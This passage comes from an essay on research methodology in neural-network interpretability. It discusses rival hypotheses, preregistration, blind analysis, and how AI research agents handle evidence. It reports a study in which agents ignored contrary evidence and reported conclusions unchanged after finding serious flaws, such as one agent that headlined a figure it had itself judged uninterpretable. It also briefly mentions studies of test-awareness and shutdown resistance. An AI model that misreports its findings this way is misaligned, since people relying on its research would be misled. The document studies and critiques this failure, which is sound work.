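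Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that publication pressure makes this worse, because one more check often seems less valuable than finishing the paper. They also argue that AI agents remove this excuse, because an agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can also try to refute one with little effort. This second argument applies even more to neural networks than to the biomedical research they mainly discuss, because an agent studying a network can intervene on it directly, while a medical agent with a fixed dataset can't run a new trial.

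### Research agents and contrary evidence

Making experiments easier to run will not help much if agents ignore the results. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues tested eight combinations of language model and software on 100 research tasks each, drawn from seven scientific fields. In 60.8% of the 800 runs, the agent left evidence against its conclusion unaddressed. In 44.6%, it set an unreachable condition for disproving its hypothesis, and in 39.2%, it reasoned backwards from a predetermined conclusion.

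The most common failure, seen in 82.5% of runs, was to find a serious flaw and then report the conclusion unchanged. One agent claimed that a simple statistical model predicted a building's energy use with 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its self-review, but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

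These percentages are approximate because another AI agent assigned the labels. On a sample of 50 runs, its labels agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of human experts. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes the 82.5% figure, because those labels require judging what the agent should have realised. They also did not test human researchers on the same tasks, so the study cannot show whether agents are worse than people. Stronger models have appeared since, but the best agent in the study still had about three quarters as many recorded failures as the worst, so better models may reduce the problem only gradually.

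Software could stop an agent from submitting a report until it has dealt with the flaws it found. Fei and colleagues think a narrow choice of hypotheses is harder to fix from outside, because nothing can flag an alternative the agent never wrote down. This seems too pessimistic, since software could also block an experiment until the agent has listed three explanations and what each predicts. The explanations might be poor, but a person could at least see that. HyVE, the agent system for explaining circuits, has no such requirement.

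Instructions can also push an agent towards the answer its user wants. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey, and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no relationship. Both agents succeeded using defensible methods. The table gives the change in a depression score for each additional unit of vitamin D in the blood.

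| Agent's goal | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relationship | −0.0045 | −0.0068 to −0.0023 |
| Find none | +0.0005 | −0.0050 to +0.0060 |

Fa and Culjak present these conclusions as conflicting, but the numbers conflict less. The second agent's interval is more than twice as wide and includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the relationship. An agent defending a favourite circuit could get the same kind of result by testing a rival with so few prompts that no effect reaches significance.

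Agents can also look for errors if asked. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a 2025 system whose agents design a series of tests that might refute a hypothesis. It matched bioinformaticians with PhDs at checking hypotheses in much less time.

### When one hypothesis is enough

Early in a project, researchers may know too little to write down even one serious explanation, so requiring them to list rival hypotheses would mostly produce bad ones. Don Jewett's Strong-Inference-PLUS, a 2005 revision of Platt's method, therefore puts an exploratory phase before hypothesis testing. Nanda's habit of plotting things out of curiosity belongs in this phase, as does the histogram in which Stander and colleagues noticed cosets.

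Researchers can mistake this exploration for a test. With enough attention heads and enough prompts, some head will appear to track almost any property. Betini and colleagues likewise argue that searching large ecological datasets can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. A researcher who finds a pattern on some prompts needs different prompts to test it, and this is also the natural time to ask what else could explain the pattern.

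A field may also do well enough with several hypotheses even if each researcher has only one. The philosopher David Hull argued that fields progress through debate between scientists with opposing views. Such scientists look for faults in each other's work more eagerly than in their own. Modular addition and card shuffles attracted this kind of competition, but they are unusually popular test cases. Most published circuits probably never attract a second team, so their original researchers are the only people likely to suggest rival hypotheses.

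Another defence is that a practical task can test an explanation instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a real safety problem. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that someone is testing it. Steering the model by adding a direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods.

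Starting with simple methods gives a new method rivals of a kind, because it has to beat them. But success on a task supports a particular mechanism only if the task includes cases where other mechanisms would fail. For a lie detector based on the invented truth direction, those cases would include popular misconceptions.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers should commit to either understanding a model or improving a score, because those who attempt both soon focus only on the score. This could happen, for the same reasons that faithfulness scores came to dominate circuit research. But researchers don't have to choose. Google DeepMind's own study of shutdown resistance began with a practical worry and used existing methods to test two explanations against each other, which suggests that a practical focus can leave more time for comparing hypotheses.

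### Remedies and the evidence for them

Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, and to list in a numbered section the assumptions that claim depends on. Authors would test each main assumption, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what finding would count against it. For the Mary and John circuit, one assumption would be that patching does not activate a parallel pathway.

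Disclosing assumptions would not require anyone to state a rival mechanism, but it could lead to one. If patching activates a parallel pathway, that pathway is another explanation of the result. The evidence for disclosure is mostly an analogy with economics, where papers routinely state the assumptions behind causal claims. Lin and Liu do not show that this practice has made economists' conclusions more reliable, and they admit that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate.

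Lin and Liu's audit provides weak evidence that criticism changes researchers' habits. On the stricter of their two counts, two of seven abstracts about activation patching used a score in place of stated assumptions, compared with all six about sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu credit published warnings about illusions in patching for the difference. But the samples are tiny, and another possible explanation is that the patching group includes more papers written to criticise the method.

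Lan and colleagues propose continuous public review. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and partial results on a shared platform, where others could comment at any time. To make checking more rewarding, contributors would build a public record of their reviews, much as programmers do with code. The platform would also track which claims depend on which assumptions and alert people if an assumption turned out to be false.

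The proposal addresses a lack of incentives, but nobody has tested it, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users, which it doesn't yet have. Its main examples of guidelines include checks on random networks, varied prompts and causal experiments, but not proposing a second mechanism. If the platform succeeds, it would be useful to add a guideline that researchers name the best rival hypothesis and the result that would exclude it.

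Preregistration has stronger evidence behind it, though from other sciences. Researchers who preregister publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Registered reports are a stricter form, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of this gap, but the gap is so large that selective reporting probably explains part of it too.

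Preregistration would be easy to evade in interpretability research. An ablation may take minutes, so a researcher could run it privately and then register the result as a prediction. A registered prediction would be more convincing if it concerned a model the researcher could not yet access, or prompts that another team was keeping secret. A researcher could also register a plan with only one hypothesis. But once they have to write down its predictions in advance, adding those of a rival hypothesis takes little extra time.

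Since the 1990s, physicists in some areas have guarded against favouritism with blind analysis, in which the person analysing the data does not know which result would support the hypothesis. Betini and colleagues had not heard of anyone trying this in ecology or evolution. Blind analysis would be simple to try on neural networks. A colleague could mix attention patterns from the supposed circuit with patterns from other heads, remove the labels, and ask the researcher to pick out the heads that perform the proposed role.

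Scientists with opposing views can also work together. Betini and colleagues describe a joint review by biologists who disagreed about niche construction, the idea that organisms shape the environment in which they evolve. The biologists found that much of their dispute came from using terms such as "evolutionary process" differently. Opponents can go further by running a joint experiment, in which both sides commit to predictions before they see the results. In 2025, a consortium published one with 256 participants that tested two theories of consciousness. The results agreed with some predictions of each theory but challenged central claims of both, exposing weaknesses that each side had less reason to look for alone.

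Opposing sides in interpretability have begun to collaborate. Atticus Geiger co-wrote the reply that accused Makelov and colleagues of defining illusions too broadly, and he is also an author of the 2024 conference version of their paper. A joint experiment might also suit the question of whether many circuits mean many mechanisms, since the two 2026 papers on it already share a co-author. The two teams would first have to agree on how to count mechanisms.
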